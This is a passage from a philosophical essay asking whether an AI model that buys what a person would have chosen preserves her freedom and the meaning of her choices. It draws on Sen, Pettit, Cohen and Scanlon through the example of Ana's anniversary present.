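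Several commenters replied that an AI that can predict your reaction to anything you might hear can steer you to any decision by choosing what you hear. One compared this to boiling a kettle, where you control whether the water boils without directing its individual movements. The author answered that someone under such strong manipulation is no longer really present to decide, but this defends the claim largely by redefining who "you" are. The commenters' objection is a good one against an AI that arranges what Ana sees, but it doesn't apply to an assistant that leaves her alone and forecasts her choices correctly.

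The determinist's reply works for Predicted only, where Ana goes on to decide. In Substituted, where she doesn't decide, it establishes only that there is a fact about what she would have chosen, which the assistant can get right.

### Two identical bowls

In the table of assistants, *p* stood for whichever of the twelve gifts Ana favours. This assumed that she favours exactly one.

Suppose the shop has two blue bowls from the same kiln, and Ana prefers neither. In 1977 the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser used "picking", as opposed to choosing, for taking one of several things without preferring it to the others. Ana would pick one of the bowls, and a determinist can insist that there is a fact about which one, given exactly where she stood. But "if Ana had gone to the shop" doesn't specify which door she would have used, and she might have taken the left bowl if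 she came in by one door and the right bowl if she came in by the other. In that case there is no single bowl she would have picked.

An assistant that buys "the one she would have chosen" is then picking at random. This is harmless, because Ana doesn't care which bowl she gets, and Villiger notes that picking at random between equally good options is rational. The same would be true of the bowl and the lamp if she liked them exactly equally, except that the pick would change which object her husband unwraps. Ana couldn't complain that she had wanted the other one, but the assistant's makers couldn't claim that it had matched her choice either.

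### The bowl or the chess set

Liking two options equally is probably less common than finding neither better and still not being indifferent. Ana might feel this way about the presents, since the bowl suits her husband's taste and the chess set responds to something he said in the spring. If she liked them exactly equally, a small discount on the bowl should settle the choice, but she might be just as torn after the discount. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls such options "on a par", meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good.

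On Chang's account, which Villiger applies to AI, Ana can drift, which means taking one present without committing to it. Or she can commit to one by endorsing some feature of it, which creates a reason to choose it that wasn't there before. For example, she might decide that she wants to be someone who remembers what her husband says, and take the chess set for that reason.

The assistant might be able to know what Ana would choose even if her reason for choosing it doesn't exist until she commits. People often make commitments that fit their character, and Ana's sister might confidently bet that she will take the chess set. There could be a fact about what Ana *would* take even if, before she commits, there is no fact about what she has most reason to take.

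If the assistant buys the chess set based on such a forecast, Ana gets the same object without the reason she would have created by committing to it. On Chang's account, the chess set is then only on a par with the bowl, whereas her commitment would have made it the better present for her. Ana therefore loses something specific even though the assistant selected correctly. But this conclusion depends on a disputed theory. Villiger lists three rival explanations of why some choices are hard: we may not know which option is better, "better" may be too vague to settle the matter, or the values may not be comparable at all. If Ana doesn't know which present is better, she needs more information, and an assistant might supply it.

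Villiger also points out that these cases will be hard for software to detect. If you commit to tennis when it is on a par with football, you will probably choose tennis next time as well, and your record will look like that of someone who always preferred tennis. If you drift, your record will look like that of someone who is indifferent. An assistant trained on Ana's purchases could easily mistake a reason she created for a taste she had all along. Villiger suggests programming AI to flag possible cases of parity, for example when the options serve different kinds of value. It could then discuss the choice with her, and she might recognise a reason in its text and make it her own. But if she just accepted its verdict, she would not be committing in Chang's sense.

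### Choices that change the chooser

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that you can't know what some experiences, such as becoming a parent, are like until you have them, and that they may also change what you care about. Bloom and Paul (2022), in *Uncomfortable Decisions*, imagine an economist who can't decide whether to take a job at another university. She hires a benevolent AI, which finds out which jobs people like her have enjoyed most, selects the highest-scoring one and declines the other. She will probably be happier as a result. Bloom and Paul agree that people want to make such decisions themselves. Bloom thinks people would be comfortable relying on the AI's analysis as long as the final choice was theirs, but Paul thinks they would also need to imagine each life from the inside, which may be impossible.

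It is hard to check whether an AI selected what a person would have chosen, partly because making a choice helps create the preference by which the person later judges it. Someone who could have become a dentist or a pianist may be glad of whichever career they took. If Ana's assistant enrolled her at dental school, her contentment ten years later would not show that it had selected what she would have chosen, because she might have been just as content if it had selected wrongly.

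Better data may not help much. Villiger argues that an AI has two sources: how much similar people valued parenthood, and Ana's own record, such as how many baby videos she watches. The first reflects other people's values, and the second doesn't include her valuation of being a parent, because she has never been one. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, adds that a score or a ranking can make such a future look more settled than it is. A model might estimate Ana's chance of getting a job, but it can't determine what it will mean to become the person who has it. Ji uses Ullmann-Margalit's term "opting" for facing a choice of this kind as one's own, and worries that people who follow a recommended path may only appear to opt.

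These arguments are strongest against an AI that claims to know which life would be best for someone. Ana's assistant only needs to predict what she would decide, and a person's decision to have a child can be predictable even if she doesn't know what being a parent will be like. But the outcome of a long, uncertain deliberation can depend on small things, such as which friend Ana happens to call that week. This is the problem of the two doors on a much larger scale. There may be an answer to what she would have chosen for each way the week could have gone, but no answer to what she would have chosen if the assistant had left the decision to her.

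The puzzle applies most clearly to choices that Ana would have made the same way regardless of ordinary circumstances, such as which door she came in by or whom she spoke to beforehand. How many choices are like that depends partly on how consistently people repeat their answers. Choosing toilet paper usually qualifies, and so does choosing the blue bowl if she clearly favours it over the other eleven gifts. When two presents are on a par, the assistant may still match her selection, but it can't supply a reason that only her commitment would create. Deciding whether to have a child often won't qualify, although it is among the last decisions that most people would want to hand over.

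## Freedom when someone else does what you would have chosen (1983–2001)

If there is a fact about what Ana would have chosen, a machine that acts on it may leave her exactly as free as she was. Sen defended a view of this kind in a 1983 paper, *Liberty and Social Choice*, with a hospital case. A patient is unconscious. The doctors know that she wants to avoid a certain treatment, so they don't give it, although they think this makes her less likely to recover. The patient decides nothing, yet Sen thought that the doctors had served her liberty. The philosopher Philip Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, quotes his conclusion: "To see liberty exclusively in terms of who is exercising control is inadequate." (How anyone could find out what such a patient wants later became a research field of its own.)

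Sen came to the question through a theorem he proved in 1970. It shows that no rule for combining people's preferences into a social ranking can do three things at once: handle any preferences people might have, follow their preferences whenever they all agree, and make at least two people "decisive" over something in their own private lives. Nozick and others then asked what "decisive" meant. It could mean that the person makes the choice, or, more weakly, that either the person makes the choice or what they would have chosen determines the outcome. The theorem holds on both readings, but Sen preferred the weaker one as an account of liberty and continued to defend it in *Well-being, Agency and Freedom* (1985).

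The two readings give two kinds of freedom. You have direct freedom over whether you get A or B if your act of choice determines it, and indirect freedom if what you would have chosen determines it. Ana has direct freedom only in Predicted, but she seems to have indirect freedom in Substituted. If Sen is right, the assistant has changed the form of her freedom without reducing it.

Pettit adds that "what you would have chosen" has to mean what you would choose as you are now. If the doctors followed the choice their patient would make after a month of persuasion by her family, they would not be giving *her* any power. He also points out that a preference can be conditional. Ana favours the bowl, but she would have favoured the lamp if her husband had asked for it. An assistant that respects her preference has to follow the whole pattern, including what she would want in situations that never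 come up.

### Cohen's objections

The philosopher G. A. Cohen made two complaints about Sen, and they pull in opposite directions.

One of Cohen's objections was that Sen called people free when they had merely got what they wanted. He pressed it in *Amartya Sen's Unequal World* (1994), a review of one of Sen's books. Sen had said that the police serve my liberty when they prevent street crime, even though they exercise the control, because I don't want to be mugged. But the police would patrol the street whatever I wanted, so it is odd to call it a freedom of mine when their patrol happens to match my wish. The Lucky match case is a purer example. Ana has a bowl she would have chosen, but she got it through a stranger's taste and a mistake in the dispatch room, and nobody would say that her freedom was respected by that mistake.

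Cohen also objected to Sen's account of well-being. Sen judged how well off people are by their "capabilities", meaning their real opportunities to achieve "functionings", which are things they have reason to value doing or being, such as being well fed or taking part in public life. Cohen thought this account required people to do too much, and he called its picture of the person athletic. A baby gets nourishment from food without exercising any capability to feed itself. An adult can get nourishment from a drip, or stay healthy because there is no malaria where he lives. Cohen wrote that a theory that leaves out benefits people don't bring about themselves "overestimates the place of freedom and activity in well-being".

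Presents illustrate Cohen's point that being handed an option is not always a loss. Ana's husband unwraps a bowl that he did nothing to select, and no one thinks his evening would have gone better if he had selected it.

Together, the complaints form a dilemma, which Olsaretti (2005) states clearly. Either Sen stretches the word "freedom" to cover benefits that people receive passively, or he uses it strictly and has an implausibly active view of well-being. Olsaretti's own solution depends on whether people endorse what they have. Sen had replied in 1993 that "athleticism was never intended" and that words such as "capability" and "achieving" had misled Cohen. He said other people's choices can greatly help someone to live as they would like. This answers the charge of athleticism but makes the first complaint more pressing, because we now need to know which kinds of help count as the person's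 freedom and which are only good luck.

### Getting it because you want it

Pettit tried to answer that question on Sen's behalf. He agreed with Cohen that satisfying a preference, even routinely, is not enough for freedom, but he thought Sen's broad view could still hold if the preference was *decisive*. He set three conditions.

The first is that you get what you prefer because you prefer it, which means your preference controls what the helper does. The helper's motive can be almost anything. Your helper might follow your instructions, or guess what you want and fear dismissal for guessing wrong.

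The second condition is that this holds whatever you prefer. Suppose you will be kept in prison whether or not you want to be there. If getting what you want were enough for freedom, you could free yourself without leaving your cell, by learning to like it. So you are free to choose between A and B only if you would get whichever you preferred. Pettit takes this argument from Isaiah Berlin and also finds it in Sen's 1985 lectures.

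Each of these conditions can fail while the other holds. Imagine an assistant that follows Ana's wishes carefully, except that it will never buy the chess set because its maker has quarrelled with the supplier. Ana gets the bowl because she wants it, but she would not have got the chess set if she had wanted that instead. Now imagine that Ana has a twin whose taste has always matched hers. The twin buys whatever the twin likes, and the parcel always goes to Ana by mistake. Ana would receive whichever of the twelve gifts she favoured, so *f*(*p*) = *p* for every gift. But the twin's taste determines the gift, so if something changed only Ana's taste, she would receive a gift she didn't favour.

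The third condition, which Pettit added and Sen never accepted, is that your preference must be decisive without depending on anyone's favour. Pettit imagines a ruler with an enormous oil income who decides, perhaps on a whim, to spend it on food, good teachers and foreign hospital treatment for his poor subjects. He is happy for people to decline any of it, so the second condition holds. He will probably continue, but nothing obliges him to, so Pettit thinks his subjects lack a freedom that citizens with a right to the same services would have.

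He supports this with another argument about adapting. A powerful master will block the preferences of someone who annoys him. If depending on the master's favour didn't make that person unfree, he could become free by learning to flatter, or by coming to mind the blocking less. In a variation on the story, the subjects can secure their benefits for years to come by fawning on the ruler and his family. This may be wise, but it would be perverse to call it a way of becoming free.

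*Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being* (Begon 2015) reports Sen's 2001 reply, which compares two disabled people who can each leave the house whenever they want. One always has the help of kind volunteers, and the other has servants who must obey. Sen would not say that only the second has the capability to go out. Begon sides with Pettit, at least on government policy, because goodwill can run out and because a person who has to court it isn't receiving the respect due to an agent.

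Some of this disagreement is about the word "freedom". Sen is right that it would be misleading to deny that the person with volunteers can go out today. He need not deny that she is less secure than the person with servants. But Pettit's claim goes beyond security, since he thinks something is wrong even when the favour is very unlikely to end. The fawning makes this persuasive, and the case is much weaker when the ruler neither wants nor notices flattery.

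### Control from the background

Pettit argues that a person who does nothing can still be in control, and he calls this control "virtual". Suppose you leave some matter to other people and accept the arrangement only because it gives you what you want. If the results stopped matching your preference, you would step in and change the arrangement. What happens therefore stays in line with what you want, even when you never have to act. Pettit (2009), in *Freedom in the Spirit of Sen*, distinguishes this from the contrast between direct and indirect freedom, since control can be active or virtual in either case.

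Pettit uses the idea to defend Sen's example of the police. If the police stopped preventing street crime, they would no longer be doing what citizens generally want, and the citizens would force them to change. This argument works for citizens as a group, but less well for any one of them. If I alone lost my objection to being mugged, the patrols would continue unchanged, so my preference fails the second condition. Pettit seems to see this, and claims only a modest, collective sort of freedom here.

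Ana's assistant is a clearer example than the police because it follows one person's wishes. Suppose she can switch it off, and would if it began sending the wrong presents. As long as it gets them right, she has virtual control over the presents as a series, but not over each one, because she would learn that this year's was wrong only when it was unwrapped.

Frankfurt's Black, who stands ready to interfere with Jones but never has to, has this sort of control over what Jones does. Yet the action is still Jones's. If Ana leaves her assistant switched on, she is in Black's position. She can have real control over which present arrives without being the author of that choice. If it is possible to have control without authorship, then even an improved account of freedom based on control may leave the original puzzle about authorship unsolved.

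### The four arrangements

Pettit's conditions sort Ana's four ways of getting the bowl as follows.

| Arrangement | Because she wants it? | Whatever she wants? | Without anyone's favour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted only | yes | yes | yes |
| Substituted | yes | yes | no, if the maker may withdraw or alter the service |
| Proposed | yes | yes, if she can decline and take something else | yes, if she can still shop without it |
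| Lucky match | no | no | does not arise |

Lucky match fails because the stranger would have bought the bowl even if Ana had loathed it. This vindicates Cohen's first complaint and explains why a satisfied customer may have had no freedom in the matter.

A perfect predictor meets the first two conditions better than any human helper could. The doctors in Sen's case know only one thing about their patient, whereas the assistant would have got all twelve gifts right.

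The third condition is harder for the assistant to meet, because it runs on a company's computers under terms that the company can probably rewrite. If the company withdrew the assistant, Ana would suffer little harm, because she can walk to the shop. (Someone who couldn't get to a shop would be much closer to the position of the ruler's subjects.) It would be worse if the company altered the assistant. It might adjust the model to favour sellers who pay a commission, and Ana would go on receiving plausible presents, with no particular reason to suspect that they were no longer the ones she would have picked. She has virtual control only if she can notice such a change, and the company would have designed this one to be hidden from her.

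But that is an objection to the maker's power, not to substitution itself. Ana could own the assistant outright and run it on a machine at home that nobody else can touch, or a law could require every maker to follow the customer's preferences, enforced by inspectors and heavy fines. Pettit allows that independence from favour comes in degrees, and either arrangement provides enough of it by the ordinary standards of shopping. Even in the Predicted only case, Ana relies on a shopkeeper being willing to sell.

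### What is left to miss

Suppose, then, that the assistant meets all three conditions. Ana might still object that she wanted to do the shopping.

This complaint is stronger than it sounds, because Pettit's conditions apply to one issue at a time, and which present arrives is a separate issue from who selects it. Under the law with the inspectors, Ana's preference might be fully decisive about the present while she has no way to stop the assistant buying it. She would then have neither kind of freedom over who does the shopping. A machine that made her preferences decisive on *every* issue would have to detect that she wanted to go to the shop herself, and let her. So there is something self-defeating about using substitution to serve the freedom of a person who wants to choose.

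It doesn't follow that choosing has value. Ana could make the same complaint about an assistant that insisted on blue wrapping paper. And the complaint disappears if she can turn the assistant off but leaves it on. In that case, by Pettit's account, she has lost no freedom.

Begon agrees with Pettit that a preference can be decisive without an act of choice, but she also wants people to form their choices without coercion, knowing the relevant facts, in a calm state and after careful thought. In Substituted, Ana gives the present no thought. The assistant may correctly predict what she would have chosen after careful thought, but she still hasn't deliberated. Whether this counts against the assistant depends on why we wanted her to think carefully. An accurate forecast of what she would choose if well informed and unhurried protects her against error and manipulation just as well as her own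 careful thought would, but it isn't enough if we wanted Ana to do some thinking herself.

In a passage that Begon quotes, Cohen wrote that the successful exercise of freedom involves two values: that the world conforms to my will, and "that it is I who achieve that result". The perfect assistant fully secures the first value but, by design, leaves out the second. Cohen remarked that the second sometimes does not matter much.

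Begon thinks it matters a great deal in politics whether people achieve results themselves, since a government that arranges people's lives without consulting them treats them as unfit to run their own. That is a good reason to be wary of a state that acts on forecasts of what its citizens want. But it applies poorly to Ana, because a paternalist trusts his own judgement over yours and overrides it, whereas her assistant defers to her judgement in every detail. If it matters that Ana achieves the result herself, respect for her judgement can't be the whole reason.

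### Fasting and starving

Sen had meanwhile been asking how economists should describe what a person gets. In standard theory, he observed, a set of options is worth exactly as much as the best option in it, so removing everything the consumer was not going to buy counts as no loss. In *Freedom of Choice*, a lecture to economists in Copenhagen, Sen (1987) argued that this leaves something out if freedom has value in itself, and suggested that choosing might be one of the activities that make up a good life.

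His example was fasting. A person who is fasting and a person who is starving for lack of food may both eat nothing, but the one who is fasting could have eaten. If the food disappears, that person still eats nothing but can no longer fast, because there is no food to give up.

To record the difference, Sen wrote *x*/*S* for choosing *x* from the set of options *S*. Let *S* contain eating and not eating, and let *T* contain only not eating. Then

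- fasting is (not eating)/*S*, and
- starving is (not eating)/*T*.

The person does the same thing in the narrow sense, *x*, but *x*/*S* and *x*/*T* are different achievements and may have different values.

This small change upsets a basic rule of rational choice, which economists call contraction consistency: if you choose *x* from a large set, you should still choose *x* from any smaller set that contains it. Someone who picks the bowl from twelve gifts should not switch to the lamp merely because the chess set has sold out. Sen's counterexample is a man who reads *The Times* when he may read any paper, but reads none after the government bans all the others. He has broken the rule, but he isn't being irrational, because he didn't want to read *The Times* as the only permitted paper. Sen's notation treats reading it before the ban and reading it after the ban as different options, so the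 rule doesn't apply. Sen admitted that once the menu is part of each option's description, the rule no longer constrains any choice. Like the wide sense of "outcome", the notation can be used to record a reason for caring about the menu, but it doesn't provide that reason.

Sen's notation also cannot capture the difference between Ana's two cases, because it records the menu but not who chose from it. In Predicted only, she chooses the bowl from the full set *S* of twelve gifts, which is written bowl/*S*. In Substituted, the assistant goes through the same twelve and would have bought any of them had she favoured it, so the result is again bowl/*S*. We could write bowl/{bowl} instead, on the grounds that Ana herself faced no options, but this would treat her like the customer of a shop that sells only blue bowls, who would have left with a bowl even if she had wanted a lamp.

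One more mark fills the gap. It is an addition made here and does not appear in Sen's lecture. Write *x*/*S*/*i*, where *i* is whoever makes the selection:

- Predicted only: bowl/*S*/Ana
- Substituted: bowl/*S*/assistant
- Proposed: bowl/*S*/assistant, followed by bowl/{bowl, no bowl}/Ana
- Lucky match: bowl/*S*/stranger

"Proposed" now takes two steps, which seems right because Ana did choose, but from a much shorter list than the assistant did. The last mark doesn't show that the assistant was following Ana's taste and the stranger his own, so we still need Pettit's conditions for that.

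Fasting shows how much the extra mark can matter. Suppose an assistant runs Ana's kitchen and correctly predicts that she would decide to fast tomorrow for religious reasons, so it serves no food. It would have made breakfast if she had been going to want it. Ana has a frantic day at work, never thinks about food or the date, and goes to bed with an empty stomach. The menu was right and the result matched her preference, but it seems more accurate to say that she missed her meals on a fast day than that she fasted. A religious fast is (not eating)/*S*/Ana, and nobody else can do it for her, however well they know her. If she had needed the empty stomach for a blood test the next morning, the assistant would have done everything she needed.

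For some activities, then, the person's own choice is part of the activity, so a predictor that delivers "the same result" delivers something else. This is a firmer basis than Nozick's remark that machines can't live our lives for us, because it lets us distinguish fasting from sneezing by asking whether the thing would still be what the person wanted if someone else had selected it. Toilet paper clearly would be, as a blood test would, but an anniversary present is harder to classify.

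### The comfortable chair

Sen's *Maximization and the Act of Choice* gives an example in which choosing takes value away instead of adding it. You arrive at a garden party and spot the most comfortable chair. You would be delighted if a bossy host ordered you to sit in it, but when the choice is yours, you sit somewhere worse.

With *S* as the set of free chairs, your ranking from best to worst is

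1. comfortable chair/*S*/host
2. plain chair/*S*/you
3. comfortable chair/*S*/you

In the first and third lines, you end up in the same chair, and only the chooser differs. Sen's explanations for why you avoid choosing the best chair include concern for your reputation, discomfort at the looks you might get, and a moral scruple about grabbing the best seat. Reputation and looks are further effects of choosing, the kind we set aside in Ana's case. The scruple is different, because a considerate guest might leave the chair for somebody else even with nobody watching, yet happily sit in it if the host told them to.

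The example also raises a problem for the assistant. Suppose it seats you at the party and, like Ana's, selects whatever you would have selected. It puts you in the plain chair. But you would have taken that chair only to avoid helping yourself to the best one, and you aren't helping yourself to anything when someone else assigns the seats. You therefore sit in a less comfortable chair without having shown good manners. The bossy host, who never considered what you would choose, has served you better.

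Pettit uses "preference" to mean a disposition to choose. For most purchases, it makes no difference whether an assistant tracks what you would choose or what you would like to receive. At the garden party, though, you would choose one chair but prefer to be given another. An assistant that follows your choices will put you in the chair you like less, while one that gives you the chair you would be glad to receive is no longer doing what you would have done. The same could happen with presents. Ana might never spend two hundred pounds on a coat for herself, but be very happy if someone gave her one.

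## What a choice says about the chooser (1986–2022)

Nobody else can keep a religious fast for Ana, but a blood test requires only that her stomach be empty, whatever the reason. Whether an anniversary present is more like the fast or the blood test depends on what the giver's choosing contributes. Scanlon discussed such a present in his 1986 lectures, but he began with a simpler case, dinner in a restaurant.

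### The diner as a forecaster

Scanlon usually wants what he eats to depend on how he responds to the menu. The obvious reason is that he wants to enjoy the food, and his response is a fairly good sign of what he will enjoy. He therefore also calls the instrumental value of choice "predictive". If Ana orders the fish at 8:00, she is predicting what she will want at 8:30, and an assistant that orders what she would have ordered is predicting her prediction.

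Scanlon adds that this value is conditional and relative. It is conditional because a diner may be bad at predicting what he will enjoy, perhaps because he is drunk, knows nothing about the cuisine, or is too eager to impress his companions with his French. It is relative because someone else may predict it better. When Scanlon goes to an exotic restaurant with sophisticated friends, he may be more likely to get a dinner he likes if one of them orders it.

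We can put this in a formula. Let *a* be the chance that Ana likes a dish she chose, *b* the chance that she likes what she gets if she doesn't choose, *v* the value to her of a dinner she likes, and *c* the cost of the effort of choosing. The instrumental value of choosing is then

(*a* − *b*)*v* − *c*.

Suppose *a* is 80%, *v* is 10 and *c* is 1. If the kitchen sends out whatever it has and *b* is 50%, choosing is worth 2. If a knowledgeable friend orders instead and *b* is 90%, choosing is worth −2. If the assistant orders exactly what Ana would have, *b* equals *a*, and choosing is worth −1.

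That last figure doesn't depend on how well Ana chooses. Three glasses of wine might lower *a* to 40%, but an assistant that orders what she would order after three glasses lowers *b* by the same amount. A perfect predictor of choices always cancels the predictive value of choosing and leaves only the effort of choosing. Someone who cares only about the dinner then has a small reason to let the assistant order, unless she enjoys reading menus.

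### The present he wanted to choose himself

Scanlon wanted to choose his wife's anniversary present himself because it would have a special meaning if it reflected his feelings about her and his thoughts about the occasion. He thought that letting her choose would be a better way to find something she would like.

Scanlon has renamed this "demonstrative" value several times since 1986. Voorhoeve reports in *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility* that it became "representative" value in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), where the examples are gifts and creative work. Scanlon called it "representational" in *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (2013), admitting that the term was slightly obscure, and "expressive" in *Health Care and Responsibility* (2019).

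The idea seems to have changed very little. "Demonstrative" suggests that the chooser is showing something to an audience, and the later names don't. But in 1986 Scanlon already wrote of wanting to see features of oneself "realized in action", which doesn't require an audience.

### Producing and reflecting

Scanlon wanted the furniture and pictures in his apartment, and even his lectures, to be "produced by and reflect" his own taste, imagination and powers of analysis. He didn't need to separate producing from reflecting, because the two usually go together when people choose for themselves. The bowl that the tracking assistant buys reflects Ana's taste, because the assistant would have bought the lamp if she had favoured it, but her choosing didn't produce the purchase.

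In each of these four cases, Ana ends up with the blue bowl.

| | The bowl reflects her taste | The bowl doesn't reflect her taste |
|---|---|---|
| Her choosing produced it | She looks over the twelve gifts and takes the bowl | She is late for a train and grabs whatever is nearest the till |
| Her choosing didn't produce it | The tracking assistant buys it | A stranger buys it and it reaches her by mistake |

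The case with the train suggests that the act of choosing contributes very little by itself. Ana alone selected the bowl, but it would be odd for her to take pride in it. If choosing gives a present its meaning, it does so by putting her taste and care into the present. A defender of the assistant will say that the assistant is another way to do this.

The defender can find some support in Scanlon's 2013 essay. Scanlon held that our choices can have this value even if outside causes, such as our upbringing, made us what we are, as long as the choices are connected in the right way with our actual psychology, including what we prefer and value. Brain stimulation would break that connection, but the assistant preserves it because its selections follow Ana's preferences as closely as her own choices would.

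But Scanlon was explaining what makes *choices* valuable, and in his 2019 lecture he defined having a choice as having what happens depend on how one responds when presented with the alternatives. In Substituted, nobody presents Ana with the alternatives, so she makes no response. But we can't learn from a definition whether her response matters. For that, we have to ask what a gift can reflect, and how much of that remains when Ana hasn't chosen the gift.

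### What the bowl can still reflect

According to Scanlon, his present to his wife would show how important the occasion was to him, because he was willing to spend time on it. It would also show how well he remembered what she likes, how much he noticed and cared about it, and his imagination and skill in coming up with something unusual and amusing. We can add taste, from the apartment example.

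Scanlon didn't distinguish between having a trait all the time and exercising it on a particular occasion, a difference that is crucial for Ana.

| What a present can reflect | What Ana has anyway | What happens only if she exercises it |
|---|---|---|
| Taste | She likes blue glazes | She judges this bowl against eleven other gifts |
| Memory | She knows what her husband said about chess | She recalls it and weighs it up |
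| Attention | She has noticed for years what he likes | She thinks about him as she looks |
| Concern | She wants him to be happy | She takes care over this present |
| Imagination | She is good at thinking of presents | She has an idea for this one |
| Willingness to spend time | She would gladly spend forty minutes | She spends forty minutes |

In Substituted, everything in the middle column is still true, and the bowl fits all of it. Nothing in the right-hand column has happened.

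Ana can accept the compliment if her husband thanks her by saying "You know me so well", because she does know him well and the assistant relied on evidence of what she knows. She can't accept "You remembered!", because she hasn't thought about the matter since the spring.

Taste is the quality least affected when the assistant chooses for Ana, because the bowl still reflects her taste even though she didn't use it. Imagination is affected most. Instead of selecting from twelve gifts, the assistant might predict that Ana would have thought of repairing the clock from their first flat, and have it repaired. Ana would still be imaginative, but she wouldn't have had the idea and couldn't take credit for it.

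Willingness to spend time is more complicated. It is a standing trait, and people give credit for it even when nothing comes of it. Someone who has just left hospital may be touched to hear that a friend had kept Saturday free to visit them there. Ana is in the friend's position if the assistant buys the bowl before she has a chance to shop. But if she told the assistant to buy the present because shopping for her husband bores her, her instruction is evidence that she was not willing to spend the time. Handing over a choice is also a choice, and it can reflect badly on the person who makes it or well, as it rather would on Ana if she did it to get home to him earlier.

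A person may also have traits that she doesn't know about until she exercises them. Scanlon said in a 2012 interview that much of what we say in conversation is unpremeditated, and added, "Sometimes I find out who I am by seeing what I say." Ana might realise, on picking up the chess set, that she misses the evenings when she and her husband used to play. The assistant could predict this and buy the set, but then Ana wouldn't realise that she misses those evenings. The example assumes that she would have learned nothing in the shop, which probably removes part of what makes choosing presents worthwhile.

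### Thinking that leads nowhere

So far, Ana hasn't exercised her traits, and no choice of hers has produced the bowl. In the earlier variation, only the second is true, because Ana settles on the bowl at the shop window at lunchtime, unaware that the assistant has already bought it. Everything in the right-hand column of the table happens, but it doesn't lead to the purchase.

When her husband says "You remembered!", she can honestly agree. Much of what was missing has returned, though perhaps not all of it, since the bowl would have come even if she had slept through her lunch hour. If Ana and her sister separately chose the same vase for their mother, and Ana returned hers because her sister's arrived first, their mother would have the vase Ana chose, but the present would be from her sister.

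Most of the representative value of choosing, then, seems to come from thinking about the other person, and only a little from the link between that thinking and the purchase. If so, Ana could keep most of that value by spending forty minutes on the train thinking about her husband and letting the assistant do the buying.

Ana could weigh up the twelve gifts at lunchtime only because she believed the decision was still open. If she had known the bowl was already on its way, she could still have thought fondly about her husband or tested whether she agreed with the assistant, but she couldn't have been trying to decide what to give him. She would have had no reason to settle whether his remark about chess mattered more than his liking for blue. The thinking that gives a present its meaning is aimed at a decision, so someone who knows there is no decision to make can't do it in the same way.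 This seems to be the best argument that *choosing* the present matters, and not just thinking about the person who will get it.

### A lamp and two antibiotics

The loss is smaller if the assistant buys a reading lamp for Ana's own corner of the flat. The lamp is for her, so choosing it would hardly involve memory, attention or concern for another person. It would mainly involve her taste, which the lamp reflects whether or not she chose it herself. She might feel a little regret at not having picked it, but nobody else has missed out on her care.

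Furnishing a whole flat shows a skill in combining things that buying one lamp doesn't, because each choice depends on earlier ones. If an assistant furnished the flat exactly as Ana would have, guests who admired how she had put the rooms together would be praising work she hadn't done. Scanlon's lectures are an even clearer case. If a talented graduate student predicted one of them word for word, Scanlon might agree with every sentence, but he wouldn't have worked out the argument.

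At the other extreme, Walker mentions in *Value of choice* that a patient may not value choosing between two very similar antibiotics as a way of shaping their life. Patients don't normally have a taste in antibiotics, and picking one expresses nothing about them. As Scanlon said in 2019, expressive reasons for wanting a choice depend on what the choice is about.

High stakes aren't enough to give a choice representative value either. In *Substantive Responsibility and the Causal Thesis*, Stemplowska imagines being in Pompeii the day before the eruption. Someone could offer her either a horse, from which she would fall to her death, or shelter in a public bath house, where the volcano would kill her. It isn't clear to her that it would be better if her death reflected her failed attempt to ride away. She dies either way, so the example, like Ana's puzzle, holds the result fixed and varies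 the part the person's choice plays in it.

Stemplowska asks whether people lose their complaint about a harm when the outcome reflects their choice, and she doubts that this alone is enough. Her example is also a good reason not to assume that choice adds something to every result. But it isn't a counterexample to Scanlon's account of presents, because a present can express something most people would want to express, and falling off a horse doesn't.

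### Choices that people would rather not make

Representative value can also be negative. Scanlon would rather not decide whether a job goes to his friend or to a stranger, because he wants it to be clear that the outcome need not reflect his view of their merits or of how much loyalty should count against merit. Sen's guest at the garden party also preferred not to choose, although that choice was only about a chair. In 2013 Scanlon added the case of Sophie, who has to choose which of her children will live. He wrote that it would have been better for her if the guard had chosen, because then nobody could see the result as representing a greater love for one child than for the other.

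These cases let us test whether a result can have representative value, good or bad, when the person didn't produce it. Suppose that instead of asking Sophie, the guard uses a machine like Ana's assistant to predict which child she would have saved, and saves that child. (There may be no fact about whom she would have saved, but let us assume there is.) Sophie is spared the act of choosing, but if she learns how the guard decided, she also learns which child she would have let die. That seems worse for her than if the guard had chosen on a whim, even if it is less terrible than having to choose herself.

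The same is true of the job. If a predictor gives it to Scanlon's friend because Scanlon would have chosen the friend, the stranger has lost it because of Scanlon's preference, just as if Scanlon had made the appointment, so Scanlon should ask for a committee or a coin toss to decide instead.

If a result that someone didn't produce can still reflect on them in an unwelcome way, it can presumably reflect on them in a welcome way too. So the bowl in Substituted should have some representative value for Ana, and more than in Lucky match, where it only happens to suit her. The assistant reduces the present's representative value but doesn't remove it.

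### Being treated as someone who can choose

At the exotic restaurant, Scanlon might order for himself despite expecting a worse dinner, because letting his friends order would publicly acknowledge how little he knows about food, wine and foreign cultures. This is the symbolic value of choosing. His 2013 example is a mother who insists on choosing her teenager's clothes. If she could predict her son's choices perfectly and bought the jacket he would have bought, he would probably like it, but he might be just as humiliated that she picked it.

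Walker applies the idea to medicine. When doctors deny a patient a choice they would give other people, they convey that they see the patient as less competent or less important. This can happen even when the choice is between the two antibiotics. Doctors don't convey this when they decline to offer a treatment that wouldn't work, provided they wouldn't offer it to anyone else in the same condition. The message depends on how doctors treat other patients, so we can't discover it by examining one patient's abilities.

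Walker is especially concerned about people who already struggle to be seen as competent, such as teenagers and older people whose memory is declining. Older patients should be as free as younger ones to refuse a beneficial treatment, or to stay at home when that is risky. Even help with a decision can be demeaning if doctors require it only of some people. It follows that a hospital would wrong its patients over eighty, and give them good reason to be insulted, if it used a perfect predictor to select their treatments but asked everybody else what they wanted, even though the older patients would get what they would have chosen.

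On Walker's account, symbolic value depends on the patient having the opportunity to choose, even if he doesn't take it up. A man who asks his daughter to decide for him therefore loses no symbolic value. By the same reasoning, the assistant would do no harm to symbolic value if Ana can switch it off.

That doesn't quite fit Scanlon's restaurant, where nobody stops him from ordering and he would be embarrassed to hand over the menu. In 2013 he said that people who rely on others for choices that people like them are expected to make can seem incompetent, to themselves as well as to others, and that not being allowed to choose is worse. Custom probably explains the difference between the cases. Patients often defer to doctors, so a patient who does so reveals little, but a husband who asks a colleague to choose his wife's present may reveal a good deal.

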